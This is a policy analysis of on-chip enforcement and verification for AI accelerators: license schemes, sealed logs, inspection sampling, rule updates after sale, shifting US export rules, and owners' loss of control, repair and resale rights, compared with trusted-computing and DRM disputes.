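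Nvidia's link caps raise a similar problem, since the US government defined a chip's link speed by the figure in the maker's own manual. An inspector could test a chip with a standard training program, but firmware could recognize that program and apply the cap only then. Volkswagen's update also shows why a signed firmware version is not enough, because a signature proves who wrote the software but not that it does what the company claims. To catch this kind of cheating, inspectors would have to measure chips at unpredictable times, during real work, with instruments the maker does not control.

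### Why chips are harder

Banknote detection and receiver limits have lasted for decades, probably because few people need what they block. DJI's zones regularly stopped businesses and rescue services from flying, and DJI eventually gave up the zones. Restrictions on AI chips would be closer to those on drones, because link caps and training detectors also get in the way of lawful work.

It is also harder for a chip than for a printer to recognize what it should block. Central banks print a watermark on their banknotes, but a developer planning a forbidden training run will not label it. A cap, like the satellite receiver's speed limit, doesn't require the chip to recognize anything. However, 600 meters per second remains a useful limit for missiles, whereas better training methods have already made the link cap proposed in 2023 much less effective.

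Few companies design the leading accelerators, so a government would have to persuade or compel far fewer manufacturers than the central banks did with printers. Large data centers also have professional staff to install licenses and updates, unlike most home printer owners.

AI chips differ most from these devices in how anyone would discover that enforcement had failed. Forged banknotes circulate, people can see a drone over an airport, and a portable instrument can measure a car's exhaust, but a developer could train a forbidden model and keep it inside one company's buildings. The closest equivalent to the exhaust instrument is Gargiulo and Kulp's current probe, but an inspector would need access to the data center to attach it to a GPU.

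## What users keep private and what auditors lose

Outsiders can find out about a forbidden training run only from information that leaves the chips or from a visit to the building. The table compares what they would learn under five arrangements. In one, the sealed log, the chip records its use internally and an inspector reads the record later.

| Arrangement | What leaves the chip | Who receives it | What an auditor can establish |
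|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent cap | Nothing | Nobody | Only what a physical test of the chip shows |
| Offline license | An identity number or a nonce at each renewal | The license issuer | Which chips asked for how much use, and when |
| Guarantee processor | Signed records of work, and any claim the owner chooses to prove | Other protected chips, and whoever the owner sends the claim to | Whether the claim is true, if nobody has tampered with the processor |
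| Sealed log | Nothing until an inspection | Inspectors | Whether the sampled chips took part in a forbidden run, after it happened |
| Continuous reporting | Measurements or usage figures | A vendor, cloud provider or authority | How much work the chips did and when, if the figures are genuine |

### What a license issuer learns

The issuer of offline licenses learns from each request which owner wants more use of a chip, how much and when. In Petrie's firmware design, the owner can send just the chip's identity number, but in designs that keep no record of old licenses, each request must also include a new nonce from the chip.

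Suppose each license permits 10^20 operations. A chip running at 40 percent of a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second uses up a license in 2.9 days, while one running at 10 percent takes 11.6 days. The issuer can therefore estimate how busy each chip is from how often it renews. If one company's 32,000 chips all renew every 2.9 days for three months, the issuer can calculate that they performed about 10^26 operations, but it can't tell whether they trained one model or answered customers' requests.

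Licenses measured in clock cycles reveal less about how a chip is used than licenses based on other measures would, because the cycles pass whether the chip is busy or idle. O'Gara and colleagues associate NVLink traffic with training and inference spread across several chips, so frequent renewals of a license for that traffic would suggest that the owner is running large jobs.

A dishonest chip designer could also use the nonce to smuggle out information about the owner's work. The nonce is supposed to be random, but the owner cannot tell a random number from encrypted data. With 1,000 of Petrie's security blocks on a chip, each requesting two licenses a day, the 16-byte nonces would add up to 32 kilobytes a day, enough for a detailed record of use.

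Some proposals deliberately add reporting. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) pairs licensing with chips that periodically confirm to an authority that nobody has tampered with them. This would give export officials evidence between inspections, but the chips would have to send regular messages.

Location checks can be more private. Petrie and colleagues describe one in which the chip sends an anonymous signal to a server at a known place and times the reply itself. The chip can then use that time to determine whether it is in a permitted area, and the server doesn't learn which chip sent the signal. Because the signal is anonymous, the server's operator also can't disable a particular chip by ignoring it, though the operator could refuse to answer any chip that doesn't identify itself.

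### The case for silence

If a chip doesn't report its use, no authority holds a record of it that someone could steal, leak or seize. A central list of large training runs would be valuable to rival companies and foreign spies, especially if it included military projects. O'Gara and colleagues warn that leaks could speed up a race between AI developers, because companies would copy each other's advances. Even the fear of leaks could make a leading developer hurry to stay ahead.

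A government could also use the records for a purpose unrelated to AI safety, such as investigating a political opponent's company. O'Gara and colleagues recall the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in the 1990s for telecommunications equipment. The chip was built to let government agencies listen to encrypted calls if they established their authority. Critics objected to the loss of privacy and pointed to weaknesses that could let others listen too, and the chip never came into wide use.

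Chips that enforce rules without reporting how they are used give more privacy to a company that owns its chips than to one that rents them. According to Ansari, cloud providers already record how many chips each customer uses, what type they are, how long they are used, how they are connected and how much power they draw. A government could demand those billing records even if the chips reported nothing. Enforcement without reporting would still spare the provider from building a new system to send customers' data abroad. Ansari notes that such transfers can conflict with European privacy law.

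Reporting how AI chips are used would mostly affect the privacy of companies and governments. In 2023, high-end AI chips for data centers made up less than 0.00025 percent of all chips produced, so reporting on them would not directly affect people's phones and laptops. O'Gara and colleagues also say it is unclear how much such monitoring would add to existing surveillance by authoritarian governments. But chatbots run on those data-center chips, so a poorly designed reporting scheme could expose conversations in which people seek medical or legal advice.

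### What a regulator cannot see

A chip with a working cap sends no messages, and neither does a chip whose owner has defeated the cap. The regulator therefore learns nothing from the silence. In terms of probability,

odds after a silent year = odds before × P(silence if defeated) / P(silence if working) = odds before × 1/1.

A regulator who initially estimates that owners have defeated 1 percent of the caps has no reason to change that estimate after hearing nothing for a year or even ten years.

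Licenses give the issuer slightly more information, because an owner who has defeated the license check might stop asking for renewals. But an owner might also stop because the chip has broken or is in storage. A careful cheat would keep requesting licenses it didn't need, which would take very little effort.

If chips enforce a rule without reporting how they are used, the regulator also lacks data for improving the rule. Suppose the law caps training at 10^26 operations and many developers stop at 9 × 10^25. The cap may be holding back work they would otherwise do, or they may be splitting larger projects to fit under it. With usage reports, the regulator could see the pattern and investigate. Shavit notes that researchers cannot yet reliably predict a model's abilities from the compute used to train it. Regulators will therefore probably have to adjust their thresholds as they learn more,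 which requires knowing what developers are training.

Wrongful blocks are a little easier to discover because the owner notices them. But a company may choose to lose a few days' work rather than reveal a secret project by complaining. The number of complaints would therefore be a poor estimate of how often a chip blocks lawful work, since a regulator who received none could not tell whether the rule was accurate or owners were keeping quiet.

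Outsiders can't easily check that the chip's rule matches the law. The firmware might stop training at 10^25 operations when the law permits 10^26, and only developers who reached the lower limit would notice. A secret exemption would be even harder to find, because if the key holder signed special firmware for a favored company, everyone else's chips would still behave as the law required.

### Preventing violations or detecting them

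Petrie and colleagues argue that rules enforced by the chip have a basic advantage over verification because they prevent violations, whereas verification only detects them and leaves someone to punish the violator. Punishment may not deter a terrorist group that doesn't care about it or a powerful state that can resist it. If a report arrives only after a training run, the developer may also have already copied the finished model to other computers.

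They acknowledge that rules are harder to implement and that whoever sets them gains great power over the chips' use at very little cost. To ban a kind of research by ordinary law, a government has to find and prosecute the people doing it. If it controlled the rules inside the chips, it could stop that research everywhere with one update, as long as the chips could recognize it. Verification alone can give governments more information, but no such power to coerce.

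Verification can sometimes be enough to keep an agreement stable. Petrie and colleagues built a simple game-theory model of states deciding whether to break an AI treaty. A simplified calculation with the limits they give shows how it works. Let the existing balance of power be worth 1 to a state, winning an AI race 1.5, and losing the race or suffering a catastrophe 0. If racing carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe and a state that cheats has a 75 percent chance of winning, then cheating is worth

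0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5 ≈ 1.01,

about the same as keeping the agreement. If inspectors detect cheating early and reduce the chance of winning to 60 percent, cheating is worth only 0.81. If nobody notices and the chance rises to 95 percent, it is worth 1.28. A silent cap that someone has secretly defeated creates this last situation, because the other states go on trusting it.

Anyone who can force new rules onto a chip can also make it report how it is used. Petrie and colleagues therefore concluded that the best way to protect owners' privacy was probably to use flexHEG only for verification, with no forced updates. The owner would choose what to prove and to whom, although a government could still demand proof by law. The researchers also describe a compromise called a binding commitment, in which owners put a rule on their own chips and cannot remove it for a fixed period. Other parties can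 check that the rule is in place.

### Reports need checking too

A false report can also look like an honest one. Ansari cites a RAND analysis of BLOOM, a language model trained with about 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP. In theory, a developer could have disguised that run as 58 separate runs of 10^22 FLOP each. If the runs used different cloud providers, each provider might report its own part truthfully, and nobody would see the total.

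A developer can also train a large model, keep it secret, and use its answers to train a smaller one. The smaller model could gain many of the larger one's abilities while staying below the legal threshold. A report on the released model would be accurate but would omit the more important training run.

Hardware can make reports harder to forge. The Future of Life Institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) describes a demonstration, built with Mithril Security, that ran an AI model on a borrower's computer inside a protected area of an Intel processor. The model's owner received trustworthy figures on how much computing the borrower did and could switch the model off remotely. The institute said the demonstration was not ready for real use, partly because of known kinds of attack on the hardware. The reports and the off-switch depended on the same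 protected area, so an attacker who broke into it could have defeated both.

An auditor can also compare the reported work with what the chips could have done, which Petrie and colleagues call compute accounting. At full speed, 10,000 chips can perform at most 2.6 × 10^25 operations in 30 days. Suppose the owner's signed records account for 2.3 × 10^25 operations and show idle time equivalent to another 2 × 10^24. The remaining 10^24 operations are too few to hide a run of 10^25 that month, although ten months of such gaps would be enough. Guarantee processors could prove that the totals add up without disclosing the individual jobs. The comparison works only if the auditor knows about all of the owner's chips.

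### How many chips an inspector must test

Random inspections can reveal defeated chips without continuous reports. Suppose owners have altered 1 percent of a large number of chips. The chance that a randomly chosen chip is unaltered is 0.99, so the chance that *n* tests all miss is 0.99^n. For a 95 percent chance of finding at least one altered chip, this must be no more than 0.05:

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1.

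The inspector must therefore test 299 chips. The number rises quickly when alterations are rarer.

| Share of chips altered | Tests for a 95 percent chance | Tests for a 99 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 29 | 44 |
| 1 percent | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1 percent | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01 percent | 29,956 | 46,050 |

The number of tests an inspector needs depends little on the total number of chips. If 1 percent of the chips were altered, an inspector would need about 297 tests for a group of 32,000 and about 258 for a group of 1,000. A large data center therefore requires far fewer tests per chip than a small one.

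These figures assume a test that always detects an altered chip. If it detects only 80 percent of them, the inspector needs 373 tests instead of 299. If it can't detect a particular kind of alteration, no number of tests will reveal it. The test may also flag honest chips. If it does so for one in 1,000, an inspector who tests 299 honest chips has a 26 percent chance of wrongly flagging at least one, so a positive result would need a second, more careful examination.

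The sample must also be random. If all the altered chips are in one of ten buildings and the inspector visits only one building chosen at random, the chance of finding any is at most 10 percent. If the owner chooses which chips to present, that chance can be zero. Shavit would have inspectors request chips by serial number and check the numbers when the chips arrive. Owners who don't want inspectors inside their data centers could send the selected chips to a neutral site, after removing sensitive parts such as storage.

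An inspector can sample only chips on a list. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by Epoch AI, a research organization, that there are 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. If the inspector could choose from all of them, testing about 1,890 at random would give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of 32,000 altered chips. But Epoch AI could not trace 4.5 million of the chips to a named company. A developer could hide all 32,000 altered chips among these, where they would make up less than 1 percent, and sampling would miss them if the register of owners left them out.

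Most AI treaty proposals have not relied on silent enforcement. Seven of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compare provide for on-site inspectors, including four of the five that limit bandwidth or latency.

### Logs that stay sealed until an inspection

The simplest sealed log would be a counter that the owner cannot reset and that only an inspector reads. It would show how much work a chip had done, but not what kind.

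Shavit's log of weight hashes is more useful evidence because the owner must later show which training run produced the weights. The chip can store the hashes in memory that only its firmware can write to, which suits data centers with no outside connection. Alternatively, the chip can send each hash to a trusted server, but it must then wait for an acknowledgment before resuming work.

Shavit's calculations assume that a chip saves a hash every ten days on average. A chip in use for 30 days then has a 95 percent chance of having saved at least one. For a 90 percent chance of catching a run of about 10^25 FLOP, inspectors would need to check 771 chips a year from an owner with 100,000 H100s. For a run about 13 times larger, they would need to check only 60, because it would leave evidence on many more chips.

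The design is less private than a sealed counter. Owners would have to report the logged hashes with hashed records of the training that produced them, and inspectors would check that they had left nothing out. Owners would also have to keep records of small training runs, because an inspector can't tell from one piece of a model how large the whole run was. To protect trade secrets, Shavit proposes checking the records on a separate cluster that both sides trust, with no outside connection.

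A dishonest developer might invent a harmless training history that appears to produce its model's weights. Inspectors can rerun a few randomly chosen segments and check that the results nearly match the saved weights, but researchers have found ways to fool earlier versions of this test. Shavit suggests that developers commit to their data and settings before training begins. Inspectors could also keep some tests secret, as nuclear inspectors do. Finding a reliable method is still an open problem. Some chips would also have to be exempt because they do other scientific work that the logging firmware cannot interpret.

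### Public license logs, refusal records and open code

An issuer can prove that it granted a license by showing the license, but Petrie and colleagues point out that proving it granted none is harder. This would matter if two governments agreed to keep certain chips switched off, because each would worry that the other was secretly licensing its own chips.

A public log of licenses could help auditors. The issuer would publish an entry for every license, and chips would reject any license without proof of an entry. Web browsers use a similar system, Certificate Transparency, to expose wrongly issued website certificates. Publishing chip numbers would show competitors when a company was using its chips, so the log could contain coded numbers that owners explain only to an auditor. If the log had 40,000 entries in a month and the declared chips accounted for only 32,000, the auditor would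 know that 8,000 licenses needed explaining. If someone defeated a chip's license check, however, the chip could run without appearing in the log.

Each chip could keep a small record of the times it refused to work and which rule it applied, without saving the customer's data, so that the regulator could measure wrongful blocks. The owner could use the record to support a complaint, and inspectors could read it on the chips they sample. If 9 of 300 randomly chosen chips had stopped a lawful job, the regulator could estimate that 3 percent of all chips had done so, with a margin of error of about 2 percentage points. The chip could also record how close it came to its limit, which would give the regulator figures on near misses.

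Outsiders could compare the rule with the law if the chipmaker published the rule's code. Petrie and colleagues want the whole flexHEG design to be open to inspection. Publishing a cap's code does little harm, because knowing the limit doesn't help an owner get past it, but publishing a classifier is riskier because it would help owners disguise forbidden training, as Rahman and Tajdari's experiments showed.

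Published code is useful only if the chips run it, and a manufacturer can make a product behave differently during a test, as Volkswagen did with its cars. A chip can attest to its firmware version, but that attestation depends on hardware the owner cannot inspect. Petrie and colleagues therefore suggest taking some devices apart to check that they match the published design. This destroys them, so a random sample of 299 chips at $30,000 each would cost almost $9 million, not counting laboratory work.

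## Changing a rule after the chips are sold

Once a regulator discovers that a rule blocks lawful work or misses dangerous training, correcting it on chips already in use can take days or years, depending mainly on where the rule is stored.

| Where the rule is | Who has to act | Delay on a chip in use | What stops an owner from using the old version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuits or burned fuses | Nobody can change it | Until the owner replaces the chip | There is only one version |
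| Signed firmware | The chipmaker signs an update and the owner installs it | Days to months to write it, then as long as the owner waits | A minimum version number, once the update is installed |
| License terms | The license issuer | Until the chip uses up its current and stored licenses | Old licenses run out |
| Code on a guarantee processor | Enough authorized signers approve it and the owner loads it | The time to write and approve it, then as long as the owner waits | A version number, or an expiry date on the old rules |

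A designer could leave a few spare fuses for later changes. But a fuse burns only once, so the limit could move only in steps the designer had planned before the sale.

A license can change only the terms that the firmware already reads, such as the number of cycles or the speed of an unlicensed chip. A new kind of rule needs new firmware as well.

### Keeping owners from going back

Rollback protection is the safeguard for firmware. If version 8 tightens a cap that was in version 7, version 7 will no longer start once the owner has installed version 8 and the chip has raised its stored minimum version.

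This does nothing about an owner who never installs version 8. The license issuer could pressure that owner by refusing to renew licenses for chips that don't attest to the new version. With 30-day licenses and one spare, every chip would have to update within 60 days or stop. Petrie and Aarne describe a stricter arrangement, in which renewal depends on evidence that the owner has used the chip as promised. This is much like CNAS's idea of withholding licenses from users who refuse verification.

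Rollback protection also makes it harder for the chipmaker to undo its own mistakes. If version 8 stops lawful work, customers can't reinstall version 7. The chipmaker has to sign the old code again as version 9 and distribute it.

An accelerator contains parts from several manufacturers, and many of those parts have their own firmware. Petrie and Aarne point out that a regulator might therefore get an update without the help of the accelerator's main designer. More than one company may thus be able to change what an owner's chip does.

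A guarantee processor keeps its rules separate from the accelerator's firmware, but the owner still controls the cables and could block a new rule set. Giving each rule set an expiry date would help, and the processor could enforce it because the flexHEG design includes an accurate clock. The processor could also refuse to link to others with older rules, so an owner could not keep part of a cluster on the old version.

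### Limiting the key holder

Regulators will make mistakes, as the Commerce Department did with the link-speed threshold it dropped in 2023, so they have good reason to want rules they can change easily. But whoever can sign an update to correct a mistake can also sign one that tightens a rule for any other purpose. A company could spend $1 billion on 32,000 chips and learn a month later that an update will halve their speed.

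Petrie and Aarne's main safeguard is to require approval from enough of the parties the designers name in advance. Different kinds of change could need different approvals. With nine signers, for example, the processor might require five signatures to loosen a rule and eight to tighten it, so any two signers could block a stricter rule. That would suit the chip's owner, but a rival government that had signed an AI treaty would probably want the opposite, because it would worry more about the other parties quietly loosening the rules.

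The design also allows an update to change the conditions for later updates. A group with enough signatures to do that could give itself sole control, removing the original safeguards. Changing these conditions therefore needs to require the strictest approval, or the conditions need to be fixed in the circuits so that nobody can alter them.

All of this assumes that the processor really checks the signatures. Petrie and Aarne suggest buying guarantee processors from different manufacturers, running the same instructions on each, and comparing the results. With three processors, two could outvote one that contained a secret bypass. Petrie and Aarne also want signatures that a quantum computer could not forge. This matters most for a public key fixed in the circuits, because nobody could replace the key if someone learned to forge its signatures.

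A chipmaker could also fix limits in the hardware so that the key holder could adjust a rule only within a set range. Buyers would then know how strict the rule could become. But suppose a chipmaker had guaranteed in 2023 that nobody could lower a pod's link cap below the Commerce Department's proposed 1 GB/s. By 2026, that cap would have made a training run like Covenant-72B's only about 3 percent longer, and the regulator could not have lowered it.

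A chip could accept a new rule immediately but apply it only after a notice period of, say, 90 days, which would give owners time to object, go to court or finish their work. In that time, a developer with 32,000 chips could also complete a 10^26 FLOP run that the new rule was meant to stop. A shorter period for emergencies would reduce this risk, but it would give the key holder a reason to call every change an emergency.

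An expiry date can protect either the chip's owner or the key holder, depending on what happens when it passes. If the chip returns to a looser rule, the key holder has to justify the strict rule again to the other signers, but the owner could also wait for the strict rule to expire. If the chip stops working, the owner has to accept an update to keep using it, but the key holder can disable the chip by not issuing one.

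Congress has considered a legal version of some of these limits. *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026) describes the AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill on chip exports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026. The bill would freeze its technical thresholds for at least 24 months after the government submitted a national AI strategy. Later changes would need agreement between agencies, consultation with Congress and a finding that they did not harm national security. But the bill would also cancel existing licenses to export covered chips to China and several other countries, so stable thresholds would not protect a company that relied on one of those licenses.

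### How often the US rules changed

Changes to American export policy give some idea of how often a chip might need new rules. Most of these changes governed sales, so they did not require chips to enforce anything. The question here is whether a chip made under the previous rule could have applied the new one by itself.

- **January to May 2025.** The AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system with different tiers of countries, took effect on January 13, with compliance generally due by May 15, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). In May the new administration announced that it would not enforce it. A chip with a location check and a list of countries that could be updated might have followed the geographical part. Its maker would then have had to reverse the update almost immediately.
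- **April 2025.** The government moved to bar the H20, which Nvidia had designed to stay below the existing limits, by requiring a license to sell it to China. A performance cap could not have enforced this, because the chip already met the old performance limits. An H20 could have followed a ban on use in China if it had a location check, or if it needed licenses that the issuer could refuse. The government's action concerned sales, though, and did not switch off chips that Chinese companies already owned.
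- **July 2025.** The government reversed its decision and allowed H20 sales again. A chip that had stopped for lack of a license could have started again after a renewal. One that someone had disabled by burning a fuse could not.
- **December 2025 and January 15, 2026.** The administration announced that it would allow sales of the more powerful H200 to China, and the formal rule followed in January. It replaced a presumption that the government would refuse a license with case-by-case review. The rule's text on GovInfo covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP, the score used in the 2022 rule) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The H200 met both limits without any change. But shipments of a product to China and Macau could not exceed half of its shipments to American customers, and buyers had to screen their own customers. A chip could not have checked either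 condition.
- **November 19, 2026.** The remote-access rule requires a license for advanced chips in data centers that provide more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or other listed countries. This is about 750 H100s or H200s, according to a TechCrunch calculation in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A group of chips might have been able to add up its own TPP, but it could not have found out who owned the customer.

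The January rule also required an independent American laboratory to test a sample from each shipment. This works well for a chip with fixed performance, but if firmware can change the limit later, the test shows only how the chip behaved before export.

An adjustable chip might not have qualified anyway. The January rule covered only products already on sale in the United States when the government published it, so a chipmaker could not qualify a newer product by slowing it down. The AI OVERWATCH Act would similarly deny licenses for chips first marketed after January 1, 2026 that meet its lower performance thresholds, even if they fall short of the thresholds for the most powerful chips. Both provisions would give chipmakers less reason to build chips whose limits can be changed to match new rules.

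### A rule that reached installed chips without changing them

The remote-access rule applies to hardware already in place. A data center that starts giving a restricted customer more computing power than the rule permits may need a new license for chips it imported lawfully, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Sellers without a license must warn their customers about this. The rule treats the change of use as a transfer of the chip within the country, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

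Data centers that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) also describes a 30-day allowance for certain shipments already in transit when the rule took effect. For most other transactions, the rule applied on the day of publication, as the January rule had. An agency used to acting this quickly may be reluctant to accept chips with a built-in notice period.

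Several details of the rule depend on facts outside the chip. Separate data centers count together if they operate as one pooled resource, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content, provided the exporter reports the arrangement. A customer outside the restricted countries can also trigger the rule by training models for a company inside them. To enforce the rule, the government relies on data centers to investigate their customers and keep records. If a data center can't supply enough information, the rule presumes that the exporter knew of a violation.

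The government also changed its reading of an older rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) presented the new restrictions as bringing remote access closer to existing controls on physical shipments. But National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that the bureau now treats some rentals to Chinese companies as having been restricted since October 2023. The bureau had earlier advised that its export regulations did not cover providing computing power as a service. WilmerHale considers it unclear whether the bureau has legal authority for every part of the new rule. A chip that had followed the earlier advice would have permitted rentals that now count as violations, and no later update could undo them.

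### Thresholds move in two directions

A limit on training compute becomes outdated even if the law stays the same. Ansari notes that the compute used for frontier training has doubled about every six months. At that rate it grows 64-fold in three years, so a fixed limit covers more and more of the work leading developers consider normal. This is an argument for raising the limit, and Ansari cites a proposal to raise the EU's threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP and review it regularly.

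Better training methods are a reason to lower a compute limit, because they let developers reach the same abilities with less compute. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance halved about every eight months, with a range of about five to 14 months. The table shows how much less compute a developer would need if each rate continued.

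| Halving time | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5.5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 5 times less | 147 times less | 9,400 times less |
| 8 months | 3 times less | 23 times less | 304 times less |
| 14 months | 2 times less | 6 times less | 26 times less |

A chip with a reliable clock could lower its own limit on a schedule, so nobody would need to sign an update. But the designer would have to guess how fast to lower it. If the schedule halved the limit every eight months and the right interval was 14 months, the limit would be almost four times too strict after three years. If the right interval was five months, it would be more than six times too loose.

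No schedule would cover every danger. Gomes (2026) warns in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that capable models small enough to run on ordinary computers may fall below the EU's threshold. He also cites an experiment in which researchers weakened a model's safeguards with ten training examples, for less than 20 cents. A compute limit low enough to prevent that would also stop almost all other work.

### Chips already in data centers

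Hardware changes far more slowly than these rules. Ansari cites an estimate from CNAS's on-chip governance report that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip metering, and that the metering would take about four more years to become sufficiently widespread. If a chipmaker started in January 2027, the new chips would become widespread roughly 5.5 to eight years later, between mid-2032 and the beginning of 2035.

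Even the shortest development time is almost as long as the period from the H20 restriction to the remote-access rule. A chipmaker that started work in April 2025 on an H20 with a location check could not have finished before October 2026. By then, the government had allowed the H20 again and approved a stronger chip, and it was about to restrict rentals in other countries.

These estimates are also uncertain. Nvidia does not publish its design schedules, and Petrie and Aarne describe their estimate of flexHEG's development time as rough. If the industry's growth slows, new chips will take longer to replace old ones, and older chips will remain useful for frontier work for longer.

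Old chips without the new rule may remain in use even after the rule is "widespread". They may provide only a small share of the world's computing power by then, but each can still do as much work as before. Today, 100,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days. After 5.5 years of progress at the eight-month rate, 1,000 surviving H100s could get the same result in about ten days. At the 14-month rate, they would need almost four months. A regulator more worried about a particular dangerous ability than about who leads the field would therefore have to track old chips for many years.

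For these chips, the remaining options are a firmware update or an added part. Petrie and Aarne suggest plugging a guarantee processor into a spare slot or replacing the server's control module, which some data centers can swap without changing the main circuit board. That module already receives information such as power use, but it is not on the main data path, so an owner could more easily feed it false readings. An owner could also disconnect an added part more easily than one built into the chip, so the added part would need its own secure enclosure around the existing hardware.

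## Owner control, repair and resale

A company that buys a machine usually expects to use, repair, modify and resell it without asking permission. If someone else holds the key that controls an accelerator, the buyer loses some of its freedom to do each of these things. The buyer pays for the chip and its electricity, but the key holder decides what the chip can do and may change that decision later. Better privacy does not give the buyer back this control, because the key holder has it even if the chip never sends out a record of its use.

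Rohlf (2024) compares such chips to digital rights management (DRM), the locks that publishers use to control copies of films, music and software. DRM also builds a rule into equipment owned by the person it restricts. Much of the argument about owner control comes from a dispute over a related technology that took place two decades before anyone proposed licenses for AI chips.

### The trusted-computing dispute

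In the early 2000s, Microsoft and a consortium called the Trusted Computing Group planned to add security hardware to personal computers. In *Trusted Computing*, a paper for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), Schoen (2003) welcomed most of the plan. The hardware would keep programs out of each other's memory, protect what the user typed, and store secrets so that only the right software on the right computer could read them.

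Schoen objected mainly to remote attestation of the computer's software. Attestation helps the owner if a virus has altered a program, but it also exposes changes the owner made on purpose. Schoen concluded that the design treated the owner as just another attacker.

One of Schoen's examples was a bank that accepts only one company's web browser. In 2003, a customer could get around this by having another browser identify itself as the approved one. With attestation, the bank could detect the substitution and refuse the connection. Schoen expected companies to use attestation to shut out competitors and force customers to install upgrades. Similarly, many Android banking apps now won't run if the owner has replaced the phone's operating system.

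Supporters replied that nobody had to provide an attestation. Schoen answered that customers have little real choice if a bank they need requires one. Schoen's *EFF Comments on LT Policy on Owner/User Choice and Control 0.8* (2003) likewise warned Intel that companies could abuse the technology even if owners had to opt in. EFF (2004) described the wider danger as a shift in the balance of power within the computer.

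A locked accelerator takes more control from its owner than Schoen's PC did. The PC's owner could switch off the security chip and still run any program, but could not lie to others about it. A locked accelerator's owner cannot switch off the rule, though they don't have to tell anyone what the accelerator is running.

### Why an owner override would defeat the rule

Schoen proposed a change called owner override. An owner who was physically at the computer could have it sign an attestation describing whatever software the owner chose, even if the computer was running something else. A virus could not do this, so a bank checking the attestation could still detect changes made without the owner's knowledge, but not changes the owner chose to hide.

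Schoen acknowledged that an owner override would rule out some uses. Online games could not rely on attestation to catch cheats, and a research project using volunteers' computers could not be sure that the computers ran its software unaltered. People could not control what happened to data they sent to a computer whose owner they distrusted. He considered these losses acceptable because ordinary PCs had never offered such guarantees. Schoen wrote in *Give TCPA an Owner Override* that the companies in the consortium resisted the idea.

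An override removes the guarantee that a compute rule depends on. Suppose a link cap prevents the owner of 32,000 chips from carrying out a forbidden training run. If the override applies to the cap, the owner can turn the cap off. If it applies only to attestations, the owner still has to defeat the cap, but can then have the chips falsely attest that the cap is working. The regulator could offer the override only to trustworthy owners, but someone would have to decide who qualified, which would amount to another license.

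An override can also harm people who use chips they don't own. A company that rents accelerators may want proof that the cloud provider cannot read its data. The provider owns the hardware, so an override would let it forge that proof. Schoen considered the similar case of an employer that owns its workers' computers, and was content to let the employer keep control.

Bechtold (2003), in *Owner Override*, questioned the proposal, arguing that companies could find other ways to lock customers in, that an override would disable some legitimate security services, and that it might be illegal in some cases. He proposed instead to keep attestations truthful and regulate how companies used them. A company could reject a customer's software for security reasons but not to exclude a competitor. He pointed to the settlement of the US antitrust case against Microsoft, which had a similar exception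 for security.

Bechtold's approach suits compute rules better because it leaves the lock in place. A law could limit the key holder to certain reasons for refusing a license or tightening a cap. But Bechtold warned that companies might present commercial motives as security concerns, and this could happen with AI chips too. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that chipmakers could use the same mechanisms to enforce their own terms of service. Nvidia, for example, could stop customers from using its cheaper gaming GPUs in data centers, so a lock that a government required for safety could also protect the chipmaker's prices.

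### Repairs, resale and an issuer that closes

A sealed enclosure makes ordinary repairs harder. If it has a tamper response, a technician who opens it may permanently disable the accelerator. O'Gara and colleagues acknowledge that enclosures could prevent developers from maintaining their own chips, though they think enclosures may still be worthwhile.

How much this matters depends on the owner's size and on how many accelerators each enclosure holds. Suppose 5 percent of accelerators fail each year and the manufacturer takes two weeks to exchange a sealed unit. A cloud company with 32,000 accelerators would have about 61 away at any time if each had its own enclosure. With eight per enclosure, it would have about 490 away, or 1.5 percent of the total, because every failure would also remove seven working accelerators. The company could cover that with spares. A university with 64 accelerators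 in eight enclosures would have about three failures a year, and each would remove an eighth of its computing power for two weeks.

In Petrie's firmware design, each license names a chip, not its owner, so someone selling the chip can pass on any unused licenses. With 30-day licenses and one spare, the buyer would have at most 60 days before needing the issuer's approval. Al Ramiah and colleagues would let an issuer refuse renewal if a chip had moved to a prohibited country or had links to a disallowed company. A sale can change a chip's location and owner, so a careful buyer would want the issuer's approval before paying.

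The uncertainty would lower the price. If a used accelerator is worth $10,000 with licenses and $500 for parts, a buyer who expects a 20 percent chance of refusal should pay no more than

0.8 × $10,000 + 0.2 × $500 = $8,100.

Lenders would have the same concern. In 2023 the cloud company CoreWeave borrowed $2.3 billion with Nvidia chips as collateral. If a borrower like this defaulted, the lender would need to sell the chips to someone the issuer would accept. If the chips belonged to a fixed pod, the lender might also have to sell the whole pod.

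Resale can also conflict with security. O'Gara and colleagues see some benefit in the short working life of AI accelerators, perhaps three years, because it gives attackers less time to exploit a flaw before the chips are replaced. A second-hand market keeps old chips with known flaws in use. This could give a regulator reason to stop renewing the licenses for these chips, which would hurt the universities and small companies most likely to buy them.

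A license issuer may also close. In 2008 Microsoft announced that it would stop authorizing new computers to play songs bought from its MSN Music store, which had already shut. Customers would have kept their songs on existing computers but could not have moved them to new ones. After complaints, Microsoft agreed to continue authorizing computers until at least the end of 2011. If the issuer of AI chip licenses closed, the chips would stop working even in the machines where they were already installed.

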